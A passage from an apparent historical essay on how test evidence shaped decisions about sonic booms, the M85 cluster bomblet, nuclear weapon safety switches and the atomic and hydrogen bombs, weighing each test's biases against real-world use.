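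By the end of the Oklahoma City tests, 73% of those interviewed said they could live indefinitely with eight booms a day and 25% said they could not, according to We Are The Mighty's *That time the Air Force bombarded Oklahoma City with sonic booms*. Only 3% of the population had telephoned, written a protest letter or sued. If the FAA had relied on complaints, it would have found about an eighth as many unhappy people as the interviewers did.

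Both sides could cite these figures. Borsky stressed in his summary that the overwhelming majority felt they could learn to live with the booms. But a boom follows an aircraft along a strip roughly 50 miles wide. If a coast-to-coast route passed over ten million people and they reacted as Oklahoma City did, 2.5 million would be unable to live with the booms.

With so many interviews, chance could have moved the 25% by only about two percentage points, but the test conditions may have biased it. Many residents depended on aviation for their jobs, everyone knew the booms would stop in the summer, and the jets did not fly at night, all of which probably made people more tolerant. But people might get used to booms over several years, which a six-month test could not show. On balance, 25% is more likely to be too low than too high for an ordinary American city with permanent supersonic traffic.

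The government went ahead anyway and chose a Boeing design at the end of 1966. The test gave opponents evidence they could use. One of them was William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist who founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. Officials also increasingly assumed that the airliner would fly at supersonic speed only over oceans. Airlines would then buy far fewer planes, which weakened the financial case for building them.

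In early 1969 a panel of scientists led by the physicist Richard Garwin reviewed the supersonic airliner programme for President Nixon. It advised the government to stop paying for the prototypes because of the airliner's noise and poor commercial prospects. Nixon kept the report secret and in September announced that the programme would continue. Garwin then testified against the airliner in Congress, where he compared its take-off noise to that of fifty jumbo jets taking off at once. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate did the same by 51 to 46. The White House released the report that August, after losing a court case.

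The Oklahoma City test was probably not the main reason for those votes. Rising costs and technical problems mattered a great deal, as Harrison argues, and airport noise would have been a problem even if the aircraft never flew supersonic over land. But the votes were close enough that several causes could each have been decisive, and the boom had also worsened the programme's finances by shrinking the market. Without the test, Congress might still have ended the programme, but the FAA could have kept saying that the public would accept the booms.

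The link to the FAA's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land is more direct. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, attributes the ban to surveys in which the public objected to the noise. The United States also had little to lose from the ban by then, because it no longer had a supersonic airliner of its own to protect. The ban mainly restricted Concorde, the British and French airliner.

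In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. Earlier that year Boom Supersonic, an American company, had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound over the Mojave Desert without an audible boom reaching the ground. The method relies on the atmosphere to bend the shock wave upwards, so it works only at modest supersonic speeds and in suitable weather. On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard. The administration wants the new threshold by mid-2027 (King, 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*).

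A noise standard is consistent with the 1964 results, since people who cannot live with loud booms might not mind quiet ones. But the FAA needs to know how quiet a boom must be for people to accept it. *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* (Rowe, 2026) reports that NASA has been testing an aircraft designed to make only a "sonic thump". NASA planned to fly it over several American communities and survey the residents, a modern version of the Oklahoma City test. If the FAA sets its threshold before those surveys are finished, the results will come too late to inform it.

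### The bomblet that did well in tests

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives called submunitions, or bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill people who disturb them years later. The M85, a 292-gram Israeli bomblet, was meant to solve this problem with a second mechanism that would destroy it a few seconds after impact if its main fuze failed. Makers and armies said fewer than 1% failed, and some governments wanted the treaty then under negotiation to exempt bomblets that met such a standard.

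*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared these claims with what Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah had left behind in southern Lebanon. Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Grethe Østern advised Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines. Their backgrounds made it hard for military officials to dismiss all three as campaigners.

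Israel had not said where it fired its shells or how many it used, so the researchers had to work that out on the ground. Each shell held 49 M85s and left behind an empty casing and a recognisable base section. A clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil, counted the shells from these remains, and compared the number of bomblets they had carried with the number of duds. Three sites gave clear results:

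| Source of the figure | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption, Iraq, 2003 | – | – | 0.74% |
| Norwegian test, 2006, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian test, 2006, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, third site | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

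King and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased toward shells that left duds. Clearance teams learned of places where somebody had found duds, so shells that worked perfectly would never have entered the study. The third site's figure comes from a single shell. At another site, a different clearance group estimated a failure rate of only 1.5% to 3%, though it thought a fuller search would find more duds.

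Selection could therefore have raised the estimate, but probably not from 1% to 10%. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, a shell of 49 would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings. Failures within a shell are not fully independent, since one fault can damage many bomblets, so such shells would be more common than that. The researchers also left out shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened. With those included, the rate at the third site would have been 25%.

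The bomblets in Lebanon were 16 years old, about twice the age of those in the Norwegian tests, but King and colleagues doubted that age explained much of the gap. Other conditions favoured the weapon, because professional crews had fired well-kept ammunition onto mostly hard ground while under little return fire.

The tests had also barely tried the self-destruct mechanism. At Hjerkinn, a range in the Norwegian mountains, the bomblets fell on hard gravel, where the main fuze works best. Only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets armed themselves but failed to explode on impact, and so depended on the self-destruct mechanism, which worked in 26 cases. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%, so the feature that was supposed to justify an exemption contributed little to the low rate.

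Some manufacturers preferred to quote a "hazardous dud rate", which excluded bomblets that had not armed and was as low as 0.06%. Norwegian researchers put unarmed M85 duds from the 2006 tests in a cement mixer for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling, and about 19% of them exploded.

The M85 did much better than older bomblets. The UN-backed centre coordinating clearance in southern Lebanon thought that about 25% of all the bomblets fired there had failed. If a treaty had exempted the M85, armies might have replaced worse weapons with it. King and colleagues argued that the number of duds matters more than the percentage. Israel fired about four million bomblets into Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left 40,000 duds.

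### From the tests to the treaty

The study cannot explain Norway's own decision to stop using the M85, because Norway made that decision before the study appeared. In 2004 the Norwegian government had told other governments that it would accept a failure rate of no more than 1%, whatever the weather or terrain. Then the press revealed that British M85s had failed at a rate of 2.3% in tests in Norway, and Norway's own stock at 2.04%. The defence minister ordered the larger 2006 trial. After the M85s failed at a rate of 1.11% in that trial, the government extended an existing moratorium on its cluster munitions. In February 2007, ten months before the study came out, it launched the talks that led to the treaty.

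Even the tests may have mattered less than this sequence suggests, because the coalition that took office in 2005 had already promised to work for an international ban. A government with different politics could have called 1.11% close enough, or cited the 0.92% from the lower charge. The foreign ministry also paid for the Lebanon study, so sceptics could say that Norway had commissioned evidence for a position it already held.

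The study may have made more difference in Britain. In March 2007 the government gave up its older cluster munitions but kept the M85 because it had a self-destruct mechanism. It kept defending that choice after the study appeared in December. In May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Gordon Brown's government announced that it would give up the M85 too. Retired generals, campaigners and other governments had been pressing Brown, and no public document shows that the study changed his mind. But it probably contributed, because it had undermined the main reason for treating the M85 differently before the decision was made.

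The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted that month, sets no maximum failure rate. Instead, it exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. The M85 meets none of these conditions. The study is directly relevant to the choice not to set a failure rate, because it argued that nobody could verify one in combat. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says the study informed the negotiations.

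By September 2026 the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 112 parties, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse* (2026), a German summary of the same annual survey, reports that they have destroyed 179 million submunitions and that nobody has accused any of them of using cluster munitions since 2008. Destroying a stockpile is a sacrifice, but the countries that joined were those least likely to need the weapons.

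The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Ukraine all stayed out of the convention, as did the other countries that still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in their war. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, and that December the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the convention. The M85 may also be back in use. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) quotes an official from Cambodia, Thailand's opponent in the conflict, as saying that Thai forces had fired it and two older types into Cambodia.

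On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention. According to Via Baltica's report *Lithuania*, the country's defence ministry argued that it needed cluster munitions because Russia and Belarus would probably use them in a war. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, said no state had left a global humanitarian treaty before.

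Lithuania also claimed that cluster munitions had improved since 2008 and that new self-destruct mechanisms reduced the danger to civilians. In response, Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study and said that no new weapon on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions. An eighteen-year-old study of one bomblet cannot prove that its conclusions hold for newer designs, but the M85's record is a good reason to demand combat data before believing another claim of a low failure rate.

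Norwegian People's Aid also compared two versions of an American missile, assuming that 10% of warheads and bomblets would fail to explode. Firing 500 missiles with a single warhead would leave 50 duds, while firing 500 of the version that carries 950 bomblets would leave 47,500. The comparison is a little unfair, because an army might need fewer cluster missiles to do the same job. But even if each one replaced twenty single-warhead missiles, the 25 cluster missiles needed would leave 2,375 duds.

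Better evidence about duds might not have kept Lithuania in the convention. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Lithuania had reason to put a much higher value on any weapon that might stop an invasion. A government in that position can accept the 10% figure and still want the weapon.

### Whether trial conditions match real use

No trial reproduces real use exactly, so it helps to know which way the differences bias the result. Bruns's bullets had more exposed lead than the Dum-Dum, which made the British bullet look worse than it was, so Ardagh could reasonably discount the result. The FAA chose a friendly city, which made a good result more likely. Its test, like the DETEX wargame, was convincing because the result was bad even under favourable conditions, where a good result would have been much weaker evidence.

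The M85 bomblet shows how weak evidence from a test range can be. Suppose a minister wants to know whether more than 5% of a type of bomblet will fail in war. Suppose also that one design fails 1% of the time in combat and another fails 10% of the time, but both fail about 1% of the time on a gravel range. A good result on the range is equally likely for either design, so it should not change the minister's mind at all.

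Testing more bomblets would not have fixed this. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 bomblets in a row to explode, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 1% (0.99 to the power of 299). The Norwegian trial tested more than thirty times that number and measured the failure rate on gravel to within about 0.2 percentage points, but that result could not show the government how often bomblets would fail in an olive grove.

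More realistic trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous. In 1999 the Norwegians planted spruce trees on their range and concluded that vegetation made no difference, but in Lebanon many bomblets caught in olive trees, which have very different foliage. Tests in thick vegetation or deep mud would produce more duds, and soldiers would have to dig them out to count them. A US Army fuze specialist told a 2007 meeting that no test can adequately replace real ageing. In other fields, fully realistic trials are not an option. Scientists running biological weapons trials have sprayed harmless bacteria over cities, and engineers studying how warheads behave in accidents cannot risk a full nuclear explosion.

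Data from real use avoid these problems, but they come only after people have been hurt, and only if somebody collects them. Britain fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003, three years before the war in Lebanon. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert in Iraq usually found two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which implies a failure rate of 4% to 8%. Nobody kept systematic records, so the finding remained anecdotal and governments went on quoting test results. A few months of careful counting around Basra could have produced the evidence that King and colleagues later gathered in Lebanon.

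## Tests showing that nuclear weapons could detonate in accidents

A nuclear weapon must explode when the president orders it and at no other time. Preventing accidental explosions is hard on a bomber, because a fire, a crash or a lightning strike can damage the weapon's safety switches or send electricity around them. Engineers can't set fire to a bomber carrying live warheads, so they burn and crush individual components. From 1974, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, used such tests to argue that the government should refit or withdraw its older bombs and missiles. Safer new weapons entered service within a few years, but one of the missiles the engineers had named, the SRAM-A (Short-Range Attack Missile), stayed on bombers ready for take-off until June 1990.

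### What the burned circuit boards showed

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Sandia reports posted by the National Security Archive (2022) show that one bomb went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, and that a single switch in the "safe" position prevented a detonation. B-52 crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion.

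In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, required that the chance of a malfunction causing a nuclear explosion before launch be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. A group under Stan Spray at Sandia began burning, crushing and baking weapon components. They found that the insulating plastic in a circuit board could char and start to conduct electricity, and that melted solder could connect wires that were supposed to stay apart. Current could then bypass a safety switch that was still off.

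By 1972 Sandia had a design to deal with this, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) describes in general terms. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the weapon, and power can get through only at two "strong links", switches that each need a different, very specific signal. The chance that an accident defeats one strong link is less than one in a thousand, so two should meet the standard of one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently, and a very hot fire might destroy both. The design therefore includes a "weak link", a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links do.

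The burned boards proved that a safety circuit could fail, but they didn't show how often a real fire would cause a nuclear explosion. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, argued that nobody could presume the older weapons were safe, though he did not claim they were unsafe. By the late 1960s, fires had engulfed 23 weapons without causing a nuclear explosion. But even if each fire had a 12% chance of causing one, there would be no explosion in 23 fires about 5% of the time (0.88 to the power of 23). The true risk was surely far lower than 12%, but 23 fires were too few to show that it was anywhere near one in a million.

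### The 1974 letter and years of partial action

Managers at Sandia were the first to reject the evidence. Stevens, an engineer who had run Sandia's nuclear safety department, describes a briefing for senior managers on 1 February 1974 in his history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). Their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two vice presidents argued that refitting the weapons would suggest Sandia had made mistakes and would take money from research, and that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway. In April, Peurifoy and his boss, Glenn Fowler, briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency that built the weapons), but he made no commitment.

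On 15 November Fowler put the case in a letter, which is reprinted in Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985). He explained that designers had expected the older weapons to spend most of their lives in storage, but the Air Force had kept many of them on alert since the early 1960s. Every aircraft-delivered weapon in service fell short when judged against the latest ideas at the time of what an accident could do. Fowler wanted the government to refit or retire seven types, including the SRAM-A's warhead, and to replace four more. According to Stevens, Sandia also recommended telling the defence secretary about the risk and, in the meantime, limiting alert duty to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

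Graves and Donald Cotter, who had succeeded Walske at the Pentagon, then came to Sandia to see the burned and crushed hardware. Stevens writes that they reportedly reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason". Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, drew a different conclusion and soon took steps to require a less sensitive explosive in the only new bomb then in development. He later wrote Sandia's plan for modernising the old ones.

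By mid-1985 Sandia had given the "burned-board briefing" about 245 times to some 2,200 people, about 800 of them from outside the laboratory. By 1990 the total audience had reached about 5,000.

The Pentagon responded mainly by commissioning studies. Stevens regards them mostly as delaying tactics, although he praises the technical work in the largest, which examined the whole stockpile in 1975–76. In a March 1979 letter, the Pentagon agreed to modify several older types but gave first priority to putting modern safety features into new weapons. It held changes to the SRAM-A "in abeyance" while the Air Force reviewed the missile's safety and studied a possible successor, which the government later cancelled. Work to modify the first older bombs did not begin until 1984, a delay that a presidential task group called "distressing" the following year. The group included a former defence secretary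 and a former national security adviser, but the SRAM-A stayed on alert even after its report.

A real fire in September 1980 didn't change this either. A B-52 carrying SRAM-As burned on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later told senators that if the wind had blown the other way, the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. The Air Force improved its firefighting and changed how crews practised starting their engines.

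### How the SRAM-A came off alert

In February 1988 Peurifoy invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, a new body that oversaw the stockpile, to a briefing, but received no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with Joseph Salgado, the under secretary at the Energy Department, which by then built the weapons. Salgado agreed that the secretaries of both departments should already have heard about it, then referred Welber to a subordinate. A year later Welber signed another letter, but he softened the wording and addressed it to a lower-ranking official to protect good relations, and nobody answered it.

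The breakthrough was partly luck. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague and spent half a day at Sandia, where Peurifoy briefed him. Glenn asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Watkins did not, and Glenn was about to travel with him. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had reviewed the weapons safety programme in 1988, was then hired to brief both Watkins and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney. Peurifoy almost missed the briefing because his boss refused to approve his travel.

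Watkins insisted on telling President Bush, who heard about the problem in January 1990, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1990). That May, in unprepared testimony, the directors of the three weapons laboratories unanimously advised a Senate subcommittee that the missile should come off alert bombers. Their advice appeared to surprise both departments. On 8 June, about two weeks after the hearing, Cheney ordered the missiles temporarily removed from the bombers, and in December he made the order permanent.

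Sixteen years and two months had passed since Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Graves. Thousands of people had seen the burned boards, but few of them had the authority to take a missile off alert. For fifteen of those years, there is no sign that the evidence reached a cabinet secretary willing to act on it.

That June, the House Armed Services Committee set up a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell, which historians sometimes credit with the decision. But the panel's report could not have prompted the June order, because it came out in December and described the order as already done. Stevens also thinks it "nonsensical" to credit the laboratory directors, who he says were unprepared for the senators' questions. He gives more weight to Moe and Peurifoy's persistence and to a leak to the press.

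Before the hearing, the Pentagon had decided to leave the missile on alert, and the Energy Department wanted to wait for a joint safety study. The public warning from all three directors made waiting much harder to defend. But the hearing probably brought forward the decision to take the missile off alert by only weeks or months, since the study concluded in July that the missile's safety was inadequate.

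### Why the Air Force and the Pentagon resisted

In May 1990, the Air Force said publicly that the SRAM-A was "a safe weapon system" and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved changes to handling procedures after a review the previous summer. Better procedures reduce the chance of a fire, but they don't change how a fire affects a circuit board.

Readiness was a stronger argument for keeping the missile on alert. Bombers on alert were supposed to take off before Soviet missiles destroyed their bases, and a weapon in a storage bunker would have been little use to them. Pentagon policy called for the maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements", so it allowed officers to accept some risk of an accident to deter an attack. Whether they accepted too much depended on a probability that nobody could calculate. In 1989 the Pentagon's atomic energy official, Robert Barker, required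 the new safety studies to estimate specific probabilities, while the Energy Department maintained that the hardware's behaviour in an accident was unpredictable. Drell's panel thought the burden of proof should fall on whoever says a weapon is safe, whereas the Pentagon's approach had favoured keeping the missile on alert when the risk was unknown.

Cost was another obstacle. The White House budget office estimated that refitting the two most widely used bombs would cost $360 million. That was under 4% of the $10 billion or more that the Air Force planned to spend on equipping B-52s with cruise missiles, but the refit would have competed with new weapons for funds. There was also a reasonable argument against refitting a missile that a better one would soon replace. But the replacements were repeatedly delayed or cancelled, so an argument that made sense in any single year kept the old missile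 in service for more than a decade.

Cost can't explain the whole delay, however, because taking a weapon off alert requires no new hardware. In 1974, Sandia had suggested restricting alert duty, and Brodie's 1977 plan included taking one large bomb off normal peacetime alert. Cheney eventually chose the same kind of measure for the SRAM-A.

### Why warhead locks came faster

In the late 1950s the United States began placing nuclear weapons with NATO allies, under the nominal control of American guards. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases in late 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and, in one case, a lone young sentry guarding them. Agnew promoted a prototype lock from Sandia that kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code, and the committee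 pressed the new president, John F. Kennedy, to act. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks, later called permissive action links, for the weapons assigned to NATO.

The military did not want the locks either. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and Jack Howard of Sandia remembered officers calling the prototype an interesting solution to a problem they did not have. But the politicians had seen the lone sentry themselves and could understand the danger without training in electronics. The committee controlled atomic energy legislation and could go straight to the president. Kennedy was also correcting arrangements he had inherited, and the locks gave him more control over the weapons. Fowler and Peurifoy, by contrast, were asking Sandia and the Pentagon to admit that weapons they had approved might be dangerous.

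A working prototype helped in 1962, but it can't explain the difference, because Sandia also had a working design in 1974. The speed of the first decision is also a little misleading, because the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers, resisted locks on its own bombs for almost twenty years. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee noted that a missile submarine's crew could still physically launch its missiles without a code from outside.

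Two episodes in between suggest that a sympathetic official could matter as much as the quality of the evidence. In the early 1970s Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission demonstrated how easily a crew member could get through the shields around the launch circuits of the Navy's Polaris missile. After Shay briefed Walske, the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. In 1972 Walske asked whether anybody could support the Army's safety estimate for its new missile defence system, Safeguard. Stevens told him that the hardware would behave unpredictably in an accident. Walske ordered a special assessment. The Army corrected some faults before deployment and worked around others by not connecting the warhead until a crew was about to lower the missile into its silo.

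Walske had written the 1968 standard and wanted people to take it seriously. Cotter replaced him in the autumn of 1973, a few months before Sandia's first briefing on the older bombs. But those weapons were already in service, which made them harder to change than Safeguard, so Walske might not have succeeded either.

### What difference the demonstrations made

By 1990 the Cold War was ending, and keeping bombers on alert brought much less benefit than it had in 1974, so a smaller risk was enough to justify taking them off alert. In September 1991 President Bush took all the remaining bombers off alert, for reasons that had little to do with technical safety concerns. Without Peurifoy's campaign, the SRAM-A would therefore probably have stayed on alert for about fifteen months longer.

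The tests had a larger effect on new weapons. Sandia's safety system entered service in 1977, and by the start of 1990 slightly more than half of the stockpile had it. The laboratory designed the weapons, and Peurifoy could refuse to sign off on a new one without the system. The Air Force had little reason to object as long as it didn't have to modify its aircraft, train crews differently or pay.

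The restraint lasted, and the Air Force retired the SRAM-A in the early 1990s. A 1995 assessment, titled *Nuclear Weapons Safety* like the House report, found that the Drell panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, partly because weapons had been retired. According to the assessment, the weapons that the United States planned to keep were fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion, though some risk remained that a fire or explosion would scatter plutonium.

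## Scientists' advice against using the atomic bomb and building the hydrogen bomb

Scientists advised the American government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan in June 1945, and against building a hydrogen bomb in October 1949. Neither time did they have physical evidence like the burned circuit board that Sandia's engineers could show. The first atomic bomb test was still a month away in June 1945, and the hydrogen bomb existed only as calculations in 1949. The scientists therefore relied on forecasts and on political and moral argument. The government overruled them both times.

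### The proposal to show the bomb first

In early June 1945, seven scientists met at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, to discuss the political consequences of the atomic bomb the project was building. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, chaired the group. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of observers from all the United Nations before any use on a city.

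They reached this proposal by ruling out other ways to protect the United States. Secrecy would fail within a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. Even a much bigger arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack on crowded American cities. The remaining option was an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. This would require trust, and other countries would hardly trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city. After a demonstration, America could tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." It could still bomb Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved.

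The proposal depended on international control being achievable. If it was not, Franck and colleagues thought that even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start an arms race that the United States would benefit from postponing. They expected other countries to take three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

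### Why officials rejected a demonstration

On 12 June Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb. On 1 June the committee had already unanimously recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant close to houses.

The committee had discussed a demonstration over lunch the day before. The physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested it, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the objections were that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move prisoners of war into the area, and that the United States would lose the shock of a surprise attack.

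After the Franck Report arrived, the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel took up the question again. Its members were Lawrence, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. On 16 June they wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Five days later the committee confirmed its earlier advice.

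Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, later gave three reasons for rejecting a demonstration. The first was that nothing would have hurt the effort to obtain a surrender more than an announced demonstration that turned out to be a dud. The first test, in New Mexico on 16 July, succeeded beyond expectations and should have reduced this worry. Some risk remained, because a test on a tower could not check the mechanism for exploding a bomb in mid-air. But there is no sign that the success led anyone in authority to reconsider a demonstration, so fear of a dud was probably not the main obstacle.

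Stimson's second reason, that there were "no bombs to waste", was true for a few weeks. A telegram that the historian Alex Wellerstein has posted among the documents for his book *The Most Awful Responsibility* gives the schedule as of late July. A uranium bomb would be ready in early August. One plutonium bomb would be ready around 6 August and a second around 24 August, followed by perhaps three in September and seven or more in December. The invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, so a demonstration would have used up one of the first two bombs but left time to build several more. It would also have meant a delay of some weeks in a war that was killing people every day.

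The third reason, that a demonstration would not have moved Japan's leaders, was the strongest. They did not offer to surrender until 10 August, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and the Soviet Union had declared war. An explosion on an empty island would have been much weaker evidence of what the bomb could do to Japan. But the four physicists knew little about Japanese politics, and they told Stimson they had no special competence in political or military problems.

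Franck and his colleagues wanted a demonstration mainly to make a later agreement on nuclear weapons possible, and had not promised that it would end the war. The panel acknowledged this aim but sided with scientists who thought military use would improve international relations. Compton had made a similar argument in a note he attached to the Franck Report. According to the Nuclear Museum, he complained that the report left out the lives the bomb would probably save, and that without its use in this war the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect. Both sides wanted to warn the world, but they disagreed about whether a demonstration in an empty desert would be enough.

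### How far the proposal got

Franck never saw Stimson. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Compton ran the laboratory that produced the report, wrote its critical covering note and sat on the panel that advised against it, but he did urge Stimson to study it. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, reproduces a memo of 26 June in which George Harrison summarised the report's main arguments for Stimson, whose assistant he was. By then the Interim Committee had already decided the matter twice.

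Nothing indicates that anyone offered Truman the option of a demonstration. In July Leo Szilard, one of the report's seven authors, circulated a petition to the president, and about 68 Manhattan Project scientists signed one version of it. Truman had already left for Europe and never saw it.

In a 1947 article, Stimson maintained that the Interim Committee had "carefully considered" a demonstration. History News Network reports that the government commissioned the article to quiet criticism of the bombings, at the suggestion of James Conant, a chemist who had served on the committee. McGeorge Bundy, who later criticised the SIGMA wargames as national security adviser, wrote most of it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, helped edit it.

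The surviving accounts also differ on how long the scientists spent on the question. Three days after Hiroshima, the physicist Karl Darrow wrote that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and had debated it with the others for about an hour. Lawrence replied that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes.

Historians disagree about whether there was a real decision to influence. Burr sets out the main positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman chose the bomb over diplomatic alternatives. Barton Bernstein thinks that Truman and his advisers took its use for granted and saw no reason to look for alternatives. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as a choice not to override existing plans. Participants' accounts mostly support Bernstein and Norris. Compton remembered that use of the bomb had seemed "a foregone conclusion", according to the museum's page on *The Interim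 Committee* (2014). Stimson wrote that from 1941 to 1945 he never heard a responsible member of the government suggest that the weapon should not be used in war. Officials most likely listened to proposals for alternatives but never treated them as options they might choose.

*Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests that heeding the Franck Report might have prevented the bombings. The Bulletin is an interested party, since its co-founder Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the report. Following the report's advice would certainly have prevented an unannounced attack in early August. But if Japan had then refused to surrender, Truman would have faced the same choice with a few more bombs available.

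Truman may not have understood what he was approving. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Most scholars doubt that he could have believed this, but Wellerstein argues that he did. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. If Wellerstein is right, a plain briefing on what the bomb would do to people in Hiroshima might have affected Truman more than an explosion in the desert would have affected Japan's leaders.

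Manhattan Project officials continued to censor the scientists' argument after the war. When Rabinowitch asked to publish the Franck Report in 1946, they required eight changes. In *The Uncensored Franck Report*, Wellerstein (2012) found that several of these changes had no technical justification. Officials had inked out one sentence so heavily that he needed the original to read it. The sentence appears to express a fear that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany".

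### The 1949 advice on the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb, which scientists in the 1940s called the "Super", gets much of its energy from fusing light ones. After the Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. He also proposed asking the commission's scientific advisers how to proceed, according to Time's *The Atom*.

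These advisers, the General Advisory Committee, met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October. Oppenheimer and two other members, Fermi and Conant, had advised using the atomic bomb in 1945, so nobody could easily dismiss them as opponents of nuclear weapons in general. The General Advisory Committee (1949) also recommended intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and studying ways to produce more bomb material. But none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, was in Europe.

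The committee's technical doubts were about ignition. The plan was to use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so the bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily and that reactors would have to make. Theory could not settle whether the fuel would ignite, and no experiment short of a full test would help much. Even so, the committee thought a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, though people often remember the advisers as having thought the bomb would not work.

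They also doubted its military value. A Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but damage only 20 to 100 times the area. The two ranges follow from a simple rule. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the cube root squared:

area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3)

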